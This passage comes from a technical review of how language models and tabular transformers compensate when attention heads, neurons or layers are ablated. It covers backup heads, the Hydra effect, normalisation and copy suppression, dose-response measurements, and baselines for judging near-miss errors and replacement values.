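*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with only one sentence template and replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages.

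| | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the right name over the other | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Direct contribution of the eight backups to this lead | 0.57 | 1.68 |

The lead fell by only 0.28 points, or 11%, while the backups' contribution roughly tripled. The backups' contribution grew as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then all three name movers, while that of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

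To test whether the backups preserved the lead, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not react. The lead fell by a further 0.57 points, to about 1.7. That is only about half of the 1.11 points that the backups had added, probably because other components react when the backups can't.

The backups' reaction therefore helped keep the loss small, but the right name would still have been ahead on average without it. The answer stayed the same partly because the backups compensated and partly because "Mary" had a comfortable lead to begin with. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Removing only one group would have made both look less important than they are.

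### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model and a different task. They gave Chinchilla 7B 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (the answer is baseball). They removed whole attention and feed-forward layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A single substitute could by chance make the right answer more or less likely, so they averaged the results over 15 other prompts.

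McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. Removing the layer lowered the score by less than the layer had contributed. We might expect a larger drop, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

To see where the difference came from, the researchers measured how much every layer contributed directly to the model's top answer, before and after removing one layer. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later feed-forward layers that had been lowering the answer's score now lowered it less.

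McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They admit the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the remaining parts rarely make up for the whole loss.

How much the later layers restored depended on where the missing layer was.

- Early layers have almost no direct effect, as the first section explained, so there is hardly any direct contribution to restore.
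- In the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a middle layer contributes 2 points to "baseball", removing it would lower the score by about 0.6.
- The last layers have few layers after them that could react, so their total effect is close to their direct effect.

When the removed layer was layer 14 of 32 or later, the layers after it restored, on average, less than it had contributed. The size of their response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in how later contributions changed. This means that bigger losses reliably brought bigger responses, not that the model recovered 92% of the loss.

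Compensation does not require dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups might come from dropout, but the model in this experiment, Chinchilla 7B, compensated despite being trained without it. Dropout may still strengthen compensation in models that use it.

The 70% refers to the score of the intact model's top answer, not to how often that answer stayed on top. If "baseball" had led by only 0.4 points, a loss of 0.6 could have changed the answer.

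### Measuring self-repair one head at a time

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of what a language model reads. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single attention heads on ordinary text. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and two GPT-2 models, and smaller samples for others, including Llama 7B. In each case they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and looked at the score of the correct next token. They defined self-repair as follows:

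*self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect*

In the example from the first section, removing a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's score lowers that score by only 0.2. If the replacement adds nothing to the score, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table includes other possible outcomes for the same head.

| Change in the token's score | Self-repair | What happened |
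|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | Nothing compensated |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | The repair overshot, and the token scores higher without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Later components did worse, which added to the damage |

The replacement may itself affect the token's score. If it adds 0.1, the direct effect has changed by only −0.4, so the same fall of 0.2 means that self-repair is 0.2. The formula therefore uses the change in the direct effect rather than the head's original contribution.

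In every model family tested, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so removing the head still lowered the correct token's score by a small but noticeable amount. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed it, although no attention head or feed-forward block comes after them. Self-repair in this sense therefore doesn't require a backup component, and the next section explains what else can produce it.

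The amount of repair varies a lot around the averages. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens each. For the same head, the repair was sometimes negligible and sometimes larger than the head's whole contribution, in which case the model did better without it. One head often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much the score changed when they removed the head. They had thought the irregular results for whole layers might come from removing too much at once, but the results for single heads were irregular too.

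Self-repair is hard to summarize as a percentage because the percentage can be very large where the removed head contributed little. Suppose a head contributes 1.0 to the correct token in one place, and later components restore 0.3 when it is removed. In another place it contributes only 0.02, and later components happen to add 0.2. The repaired shares are 30% and 1,000%, which average 515%. Capping each share at 100% lowers the average to 65%, while dividing the total restored by the total contributed (0.5 out of 1.02) gives 49%. Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, and capped the shares when they reported percentages. The 70% that McGrath and colleagues reported comes from fitting a line through many prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with a capped average.

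Rushing and Nanda informally observe that the model doesn't seem to self-repair when induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token are removed. They suggest that the tasks these heads perform may be so basic that the model always relies on dedicated heads for them.

### The same loss in a small model and a large one

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether compensation in the name task depends on a model's size. They compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they set the outputs of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero, starting with the strongest. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they estimated the effect of removing heads that had together contributed exactly 0.5 points to the right name's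 lead.

In the smallest model, the rest of the network restored about 0.55 points, and the lead ended up slightly larger than before. In the largest, it restored only about 0.12, leaving a loss of 0.38. Someone who measured only the change in the lead would conclude that these heads do nothing in the smallest model and matter a lot in the largest, even though they directly contributed the same amount in both.

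In both intact models, the right name led by about 4 points, so a loss of 0.5 would not have changed the average answer even without compensation. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found a case where compensation kept the right name ahead. After they removed enough heads, the wrong name would have led on average if the remaining contributions had kept their original values, but the measured lead still favoured the right name.

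They also found that models can compensate when heads are damaged but not removed. In Pythia-410M, they deliberately damaged ten name-retrieving heads by rounding their weights to a few coarse values. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 points, but the lead fell by only 0.54.

The decline with size also appeared in a second family of models, OPT. It concerns one task and one group of heads, so it doesn't show that large models compensate less in general. It also doesn't show that small models have better backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some of what looks like repair may be opposition that was already present in the intact model and weakens after the removal.

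### Skipping layers in models for tables

Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, looked for self-repair in transformers that work with tables instead of text. Such a model might receive medical records, each labeled by whether the patient has a disease, and then predict the labels of new patients without any change to its weights. Balef and colleagues tested six of these models on 49 two-class datasets. They scored the predictions by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model gives a random member of one class a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

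In one experiment, researchers skipped one layer at a time and passed the previous layer's output straight to the next layer. Skipping an early layer generally did the most damage, while skipping a middle or late one made little or no difference to the final predictions.

Removing a layer may barely change the answer because the layer contributes little, or because later layers make up for its absence. To distinguish the two, Balef and colleagues trained a separate output stage for each layer that turns its activations into predictions. They could then skip a layer and measure the quality of the predictions after each later one. If quality drops just after the skipped layer and then recovers, later layers have made up for the loss.

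This pattern appeared in the middle and later layers, most clearly in a model called TabPFN(v2). Predictions often did not recover from skipping an early layer, especially the first. Similarly, removing an early layer from Chinchilla 7B did a lot of damage through the layers that depended on it.

Two of the models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, were less sensitive to losing early layers. Both process the table more thoroughly before it reaches the first of these layers. LimiX-16M, a larger relative of LimiX-2M that lacks this earlier processing, depends more on its first few layers. Balef and colleagues conclude that the first layers mainly convert the raw input into a form that the rest of the network can use. Losing them matters less if an earlier stage has already done this.

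Part of the drop just after a skipped layer, and of the recovery that follows, could reflect how well the output stage decodes the activations rather than how much information the model has lost and regained. If the output stage has learned to decode activations only from the intact model, it may decode unfamiliar ones poorly even when they contain the same information.

Another experiment shows how one layer could replace another. Balef and colleagues trained a small model with six different layers and a second model that applied a single layer six times. The two performed almost equally well, while a model that applied one layer only once did clearly worse. Repeating the same operation six times was evidently enough for these tasks. This experiment doesn't show that the layers of a larger model also perform similar operations, but if they do, the next layer could perform much of a missing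 layer's computation.

### What an unchanged answer can hide

Even when a model gives the same answer after a removal, its other scores may have changed. The table shows an invented example for the sentence about Mary and John, with only three possible answers. Each cell gives the score, followed by the probability.

| Model | Mary | the | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.0 (72%) | 4.0 (26%) | 1.5 (2%) |
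| Without part C | 4.2 (54%) | 4.0 (44%) | 0.7 (2%) |
| Without part D | 5.0 (54%) | 4.0 (20%) | 4.3 (27%) |

The answer is "Mary" in every row, so accuracy doesn't change and there are no wrong answers to examine. Yet both removals lower the model's confidence from 72% to 54%, for different reasons. Part C raised the scores of both names equally, and without it "the" is a close second. Part D lowered the score of "John", which moves from last place to second when Part D is removed.

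Most studies of this task report the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John", which would reveal only one of these changes. The difference falls from 3.5 to 0.7 without D but stays at 3.5 without C. This also matters in the real model, GPT-2 small, which almost always prefers the right name to the other one but gives it a probability of only 49% on average, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens. We can't tell from the small losses that Wang and colleagues and Gong and colleagues measured whether the right name lost probability to those tokens.

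They are also averages over many sentences. A fall of 0.28 points could mean that every sentence lost 0.28, or that one in ten lost 2.8 and the others lost nothing. In the second case, if an affected sentence had started with the average lead of 2.57, the model would now complete it with the wrong name. Since self-repair varies so much from token to token, we can't assume the loss is spread evenly.

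ROC-AUC can also stay the same when a model's confidence changes, because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks the rows of a table. If skipping a layer moved every predicted probability halfway towards 50%, the model would be much less confident, but its ROC-AUC would be the same.

When the answer doesn't change, recording the model's second choice still gives us some of what we would learn from an error, because it shows which answer is closest to replacing the first. With C removed, lowering the score of "Mary" by another 0.3 points would change the answer to "the", while with D removed, it would take another 0.8 points to change the answer, which would then be "John".

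## What produces the compensation?

When a last-layer head is removed, no later component can make up for it. Rushing and Nanda traced the self-repair of these heads to the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size.

### Dividing by a smaller number

Call this factor *S*. A token's score is the sum of all the contributions to it, divided by *S*. Removing a head changes the sum, but it also changes the factor, to *S′*. The model now divides everything that remains by *S′* instead of *S*, which has the same effect as multiplying by *S / S′*:

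*new score = (S / S′) × (old score + change in the head's direct effect)*

Subtracting the old score gives the change:

*change in score = (S / S′ − 1) × old score + (S / S′) × change in the head's direct effect*

Suppose the right token's score is 12, the head contributes 1 point, and removing the head shrinks the factor from *S* = 100 to *S′* = 98. Then *S / S′* is about 1.02. The first term adds 0.24 and the second subtracts 1.02, so the score falls by 0.78 instead of 1. The self-repair is 0.22, even though no other component's output has changed.

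Normalisation makes the loss look smaller in the right token's score, but it can't change which token comes first, because it rescales every token's score by the same factor. Suppose the runner-up scores 11.5 before the removal and the head contributes nothing to that score. After the removal, the runner-up scores 11.73 and the right token 11.22. The runner-up would also have come first, by 11.5 to 11, if the divisor had stayed at 100.

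The factor usually shrinks because components that support the same answer tend to write in similar directions. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 and the head's output has a length of 1. Removing the output leaves a length of 9 if it points the same way as the rest of the stream, but 9.95 if it is at right angles to the rest. A substitute output from unrelated text probably points in a different direction, so it restores little of the lost length.

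Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. The factor shrank on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and all of them after zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though the head had contributed positively to it.

For heads in earlier layers, they added up the changes in what all later components contributed and attributed the rest of the self-repair to normalisation. Across many layers of several models, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's share at 100%. The same average could also result if normalisation restored more than the whole loss on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others.

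### Neurons that have less to cancel

A later neuron can subtract part of what an earlier head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the score for "Rome", and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, and the score falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, so the self-repair is 0.7.

Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction "erasure". It produces self-repair only if the neuron responds to the head. If some earlier component drove both, removing the head would leave the subtraction in place.

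McGrath and colleagues had seen whole feed-forward layers lower an answer's score less after a removal. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda removed an attention head just before the last feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer restored the correct token's score the most. On each token, they picked the neuron that restored the most. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's score before the removal and lowered it less afterward, even though the layer as a whole usually raised that score.

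A few neurons can produce much of the compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each layer, but after the removal of one head, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

This evidence has a weakness, because picking the neuron whose contribution rises most favours neurons that started low. Some of these would probably show the same pattern after a disturbance unrelated to the head. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly and largely cancel each other out, so erasure is only part of what happens in the layer.

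### A head that suppresses repetition

Attention heads can cancel earlier contributions too. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, known as L10H7. They found that it does the same job on ordinary text as in sentences about Mary and John, which they describe in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they favour "love".
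2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which helps "war" to win.

The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 96% of the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts a token, the head's weights favour attending to that same token over any other. When McDougall and colleagues disabled everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

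In the name task, the name movers copy "Mary", and L10H7 then lowers the score of "Mary". Without the name movers, L10H7 has much less to suppress. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that both negative heads receive from the name movers with one from sentences with other names. The heads had attended more to "Mary" than to "John", but after the replacement they attended almost equally to both.

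They then removed the three name movers and compared each later head's contribution to the right name's lead before and after. The two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, accounted for 39% of the total increase. These two heads can also compensate for each other. Once L10H7 has suppressed a word, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress more.

Copy suppression also suggests that when removing L10H7 itself changes the model's answer, the new answer will often repeat an earlier word, as in "All's fair in love and love". McDougall and colleagues sampled the cases where removing the head hurt the model's predictions most, and 80% of the sampled cases met their criteria for copy suppression. They did not count how often the repeated word became the model's answer.

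### Heads that copy a name when others have not

The backup name movers respond to the same signal in the opposite way. They attend to "Mary" less when the name movers copy it more strongly. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to "Mary" more, and because they copy what they attend to, they raise its score. L10H7 attends to "Mary" less and stops lowering its score, which also favors "Mary", the correct name.

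McDougall and colleagues used 141 names to infer the backups' behaviour from the weights that connect the two groups of heads. They could not identify exactly which signal the backups respond to. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the score of "Mary" hardly changed what most of the backups contributed, so those backups must respond mainly to another part of that output.

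### Ablation as a dose

Erasure neurons, copy suppression and backup heads all involve a later component that reads an earlier one and either counteracts it or does less because of it. An ablation shows the later component in only two states, before and after the earlier one is removed. In an October 2026 paper, Ahmad and colleagues measured the states in between.

Four instruction-tuned models, with seven to nine billion parameters each, judged whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the experiment used only pairs that the model judged correctly. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

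They then set the core to values between its two natural activations, and beyond them. Their scale, which they call the dose, amounts to this:

*dose = (value − midpoint) / (normal activation − midpoint)*

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's activations on the two statements. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither verdict, and a dose of −1 sets it to its activation on the partner statement.

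Every ordinary ablation also has a dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation removes the difference between the two statements, but it isn't neutral on either. On the true statement, the dose is (0 − 3) / (5 − 3) = −1.5, which pushes the verdict toward "false" more strongly than the neuron's normal activation on the false statement does. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 3) / (1 − 3) = +1.5, so the same ablation strengthens the correct verdict.

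Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if true and false statements are equally common. But when the two activations in a pair are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose, and the dose reached 5.1 in the experiments. With resample ablation, the dose stays near +1 if the substitute comes from a statement of the same kind and falls to near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind. Some of the variation in self-repair from token to token may therefore come from the random choice of substitute. Ahmad and colleagues derived this from their model but did not test it on the ordinary text where Rushing and Nanda found the variation.

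### A straight line with a fixed slope

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what later components contributed to the verdict. They gave a component the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the same dose there, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, most contributions came close to a straight line:

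*E(dose) = own + gain × dose*

The *own* term is what the component contributes, using information from elsewhere, when the core is neutral. The *gain* is how strongly, and in which direction, the component responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay, because it passes on the core's signal.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B that raises the score of "false". Its own term is about −0.39 and its gain about −0.40. According to the line, it should contribute −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 with the core neutral (a dose of 0) and almost nothing with the core at −1. The measured contributions on true and false statements were −0.77 and −0.75 in the intact model, and 0.02 and 0.05 at −1. If someone ablated the core and landed at a dose of 0, they would see this neuron's opposition halve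 and might call that a repair, even though the same line would still describe its contribution.

The study covered 81 neurons and other directions that come after the core. Of these, 68 had a gain clearly different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them by running the models at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation in the new measurements, depending on the model.

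The gains also have some basis in the weights. A component can respond directly to the core only if its input weights point partly along the direction in which the core writes. Components with greater alignment tended to have stronger gains, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't predict the gain's exact value or sign. It also correlates about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model, so Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that the weights encode the gain separately.

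In the three models that Ahmad and colleagues checked, the average verdict was still right with the core at −1, and most of the remaining margin must have come from evidence outside the core and the counterweight neurons. Cancelling the strongest counterweight's contribution at that dose lowered the margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08 in Gemma, but only from 1.44 to 1.42 in Llama. In Qwen it raised the margin, because the counterweight was still pushing against the right verdict.

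### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, with two of the three name movers as the core. Earlier research had identified the relevant heads, so they could not choose heads to suit their account. Of the ten heads that come after the core, seven followed a straight line, all with negative gains. These were L10H7, five backup name movers and the third name mover, which contributes more when the other two contribute less.

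Gong and colleagues found that the backups together support "Mary" even in the intact model, so a negative gain doesn't mean that a head opposes the right name. The backups count as counterweights because the name movers' signal suppresses them, as McDougall and colleagues had inferred from the weights. Across the ten heads, the strength of the gain also correlated (0.82) with how well the core's output aligned with the weights that determine what a head looks for, but not with how well it aligned with the weights for what the head finds or copies.

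L10H7 had a gain of −0.89, seven times the next largest. It looks more dominant here than in the earlier experiment, where it shared 39% with L11H10. The two results are hard to compare because McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and counted only direct contributions, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two of them and measured total effects.

Two backups showed no clear response to the core. L11H10 did respond, but its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L10H7 was interfering, since much of the information about the core reaches L11H10 through that head. When they controlled L10H7 along with the name movers, L11H10's contribution also changed linearly with the dose.

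### A line or a threshold

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is the release of existing opposition. The alternative is a dormant backup, which does not respond to the core's signal until that signal is weak enough. The table shows three hypothetical components whose contributions all rise by 0.8 as the dose falls from +1 to −1.

| Dose | Counterweight that opposes the answer | Counterweight that starts at zero | Dormant backup |
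|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| +½ | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| −½ | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would not distinguish the last two components, because both contribute nothing in the intact model and 0.8 after the full swap. The doses in between distinguish them, since the counterweight responds to any weakening of the core, while the backup starts contributing only once its signal is gone. Finding a threshold therefore requires several doses between the intact model and the full swap, spaced closely enough to show where the curve bends.

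Most of the components tested appear to respond gradually, but the measurements don't establish that the response is exactly linear. Slightly bent curves predicted the extra doses better than straight lines did, although the bend hardly changed the gains. For one of Mistral's larger counterweights, a straight line fitted the original three doses fairly well but predicted the extra doses no better than a constant. Beyond −1, most contributions levelled off, so the law holds only within the range of activations that the core normally takes.

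Ahmad and colleagues state several other limits. Apart from the test on GPT-2 small, they studied one task, read from a single token. They chose components whose weights raise or lower words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the rest of the model. Their results also don't rule out a component that switches on only after an ablation.

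Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation, while Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. The dose experiments show that different components can respond in the same form, but not that they work in the same way. L10H7 compensates by suppressing less, and the backups compensate by copying more. Final normalisation works differently from both, since it involves no component that reads the core.

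### Why one estimate is 4.5% and the other 30%

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether normalisation could explain their results and found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of any change they checked. The highest figure came from a counterweight neuron in Qwen, whose contribution on true statements rose by 6.94, from −2.86 in the intact model to 4.08 at a dose of −7. The residual stream had grown at that dose, so the final division shrank every contribution by 11%. This alone would have moved the neuron's contribution from −2.86 to about −2.55, a rise of 0.31, or 4.5% of the total. The division could not have made the contribution positive, because dividing by a positive number does not change the sign.

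The 4.5% figure doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because the two are percentages of different things. Their estimate is a share of what a removed head had contributed to the correct token in ordinary text, while the 4.5% is a share of the change in one later neuron's contribution to a true-or-false verdict. The 4.5% figure comes from three neurons, one in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model.

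Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in the same direction as the stream. A swap replaces that output with another signal, which is larger at high doses, so the stream can grow. Ahmad and colleagues say that their ceiling does not apply to deletion, and that deletion experiments still need to control for normalisation.

### Why models compensate at all

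These mechanisms probably serve some purpose in the intact model and were not learned to withstand ablation, since Chinchilla 7B compensated despite being trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues suggest that copy suppression may have developed to stop the model from repeating words too readily or to limit its confidence. In GPT-2 small, removing L10H7's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

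They also considered whether copy suppression might correct a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, as GPT-2 small does. This can't be the whole explanation, since they found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Training a model to follow instructions doesn't create the counterweights either, because Ahmad and colleagues found the strongest ones active in all four models before that training.

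A more general explanation is iterative refinement, which Rushing and Nanda trace to 2017 research on residual networks. It holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the answer, and that many layers act to reduce the error remaining in it. If one layer is missing, the next receives a draft with a larger error and makes a larger correction.

Suppose the right token should score 8, and each of three layers adds half of what is still missing. They add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. Without the first layer, the second adds 4 and the third adds 2, for a total of 6. The first layer's direct effect was 4, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. The second layer adds 4 minus half of whatever the first layer added, so its contribution plotted against the first layer's is a straight line with a negative slope. The second layer is a counterweight in the sense used by Ahmad and colleagues,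 although it never opposes the right token and was never dormant.

Rushing and Nanda found some evidence for this in attention heads. They added a head's output to its own input, as if an earlier component had already produced that output. Some heads then contributed less, and one in GPT-2 medium contributed less the more they added. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names.

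Other heads contributed more when given their own output, the opposite of what refinement predicts. Induction heads also seem to have no replacement, and some steps in the name task must happen in order, such as detecting the repeated name before steering away from it. So refinement may describe only some of a model's tasks.

Recovery from damaged input may have a similar origin. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, without showing them any damaged sequences. They then erased or replaced some of the numbers. The larger of the two models still gave the right continuation about half the time when 40% of the numbers were damaged. After some further training on damaged sequences, it reached the same accuracy with 90% damaged.

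The researchers ran the model on a damaged sequence and restored its normal activations at one position at a time to see where the recovery happened. In the first layer, restoring a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth of the ten layers, restoring intact positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model produces its answer. Disabling some or all of the eight heads in any one layer changed accuracy little on average, so no single layer's heads were responsible for the recovery.

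Garg and Beck describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it, because the damage is in the input, not the network. The undamaged numbers in a sequence can be enough to determine the next one, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model restored anything. The experiment does show that a network can learn to tolerate damage that was absent from its training.

They found a similar pattern in five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, where they also moved the internal state step by step from its normal value towards the one produced by damaged input. For small steps, the right answer's score changed almost linearly. At the full distance, the linear prediction's error was about eight times as large when the model had failed to recover as when it had succeeded. The contributions that Ahmad and colleagues measured were also linear only while the core stayed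 within its normal range.

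## Which comparisons separate a part's role from the effect of the method?

Ablation removes the information a component computed, but it also puts the rest of the network in an unusual state. A wrong answer may come from the lost information, from the unusual state, or from a mistake the intact network was already close to making. To attribute a pattern of wrong answers to the removed component, we need to know which wrong answers would have appeared without the loss of that particular information.

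### Three baselines for near misses

The answers to examine are those on newly wrong inputs, which the intact model got right and the ablated model gets wrong. We first need a rule for what counts as a near miss, such as any wrong class in the right superclass. The near-miss share is then:

*N = newly wrong inputs answered with a near miss / all newly wrong inputs*

Guessing is too low a bar for this number, since the intact networks of Tuladhar and colleagues already put 39.37% of their errors in the right superclass. Three other baselines are more demanding:

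- The usual-confusion baseline is the share of near misses among the intact model's own errors.
- The second-choice baseline is the share of newly wrong inputs on which the intact model's second-highest answer was a near miss.
- The null baseline is the share of near misses among the new errors that follow a size-matched null, a disturbance with the same size and place as the ablation but unrelated to what the component computed.

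Each gives a ratio:

*ratio = N after the ablation / near-miss share in the baseline*

The intact model's usual confusions are the easiest baseline to obtain, but they come from inputs that were too hard for it, while the new errors are on inputs it had classified correctly. The mix of classes may also differ. If a removal mainly affects flowers, and the model usually confuses flowers with other flowers, a baseline averaged over all classes will be too low. A separate baseline for each true class, weighted by that class's share of the new errors, corrects for the difference in class mix.

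The second choice avoids both problems because it uses the same inputs. But a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the part had no role. In the leopard example, part A had a role even though removing it only moved the network to its second choice, jaguar.

Only the null imitates the disturbance itself, but it may cause far fewer errors than the real ablation, and mild damage tends to produce a larger share of near misses. If the null causes 40 new errors and the ablation causes 400, it is worth adding a second, larger disturbance that also causes about 400.

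### An invented example: 42% and 75%

Suppose removing part P from a classifier causes 400 new errors, removing part Q also causes 400, and all three baselines are 41% for both parts.

| | Without P | Without Q |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses among 400 new errors | 168 (42%) | 300 (75%) |
| Near misses expected from the baseline | 164 (41%) | 164 (41%) |
| Ratio | 1.02 | 1.83 |

If the errors are independent, chance alone typically moves the number of near misses by about 10 in either direction. The result for P is four above the baseline, so it is no evidence that removing P favours near misses, even though 42% is about ten times what guessing would give. The result for Q is 136 above the baseline, which chance can't explain. Removing Q does favour near misses, perhaps because Q helps to tell members of the same category apart.

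The number of errors also matters. With only 12 new errors, 75% is nine near misses, compared with about five expected from the baseline. Nine or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the result is weak evidence if the researcher has tested dozens of components.

The baselines can also disagree. Suppose the second choice was a near miss on 74% of the inputs that Q's removal affected. The ratio to that baseline is only 1.01, so the model just fell back on its second choices. We would then want to know why removing Q affected those inputs and not others. Reporting the two percentages along with the ratio also helps, because the highest possible ratio is 2.4 when the baseline is 41% and 25 when it is 4%.

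### What to record beside the top answer

Two ablations can both change a network's answer from "leopard" to "jaguar" and still do very different damage. The rank of the correct answer and its margin behind the top answer distinguish the two cases. If leopard falls only to second, a tenth of a point behind, this suggests that the network has lost a little of the evidence separating two close rivals, whereas a fall to fortieth suggests that it has lost most of its evidence for leopards.

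Confidence is also worth recording because it can change on its own, but it is a poor substitute for the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that probability depends exponentially on the scores, so it exaggerates changes near a threshold and hides changes elsewhere. They recommend using several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly proportional to the scores.

The choice of measure can change which part of a model looks important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both probability and logit difference to measure the effects of the same interventions on GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers while the model recalled facts. The last token of the subject's name stood out much more with probability than with logit difference.

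### What takes the removed part's place

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement value does harm. Deletion removes information, while spoofing inserts false information. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If the component instead receives its value for the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%.

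The usual ways of replacing a part's output insert different values. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for trucks, 5 for house cats and 9 for leopards, and later layers choose the class whose usual value is closest to the one they receive. Half of the pictures show trucks, 20% show house cats and 30% show leopards.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Answer on a leopard photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | truck |
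| Mean | 4.2, the average output | house cat |
| Peak | 1, the most common output | truck |
| Resample | 1, 5 or 9, from a random picture | truck 50%, house cat 20%, leopard 30% |
| Optimal | the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average | depends on how later layers treat values in between |

None of these values carries information about the current picture, yet mean ablation produces a wrong label close to the correct one, while peak ablation produces one far from it. Someone who tried only mean ablation might conclude that the network still recognised some kind of cat, although "house cat" came entirely from the replacement value of 4.2. The dose experiments in the previous section showed that zero isn't neutral either, unless the component's normal outputs are centred on it.

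Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to minimize spoofing. The method replaces a part's output with a constant, starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the intact model's, averaged over the task. No other input-independent replacement can do better on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, and the best constant's loss is no higher than that average.

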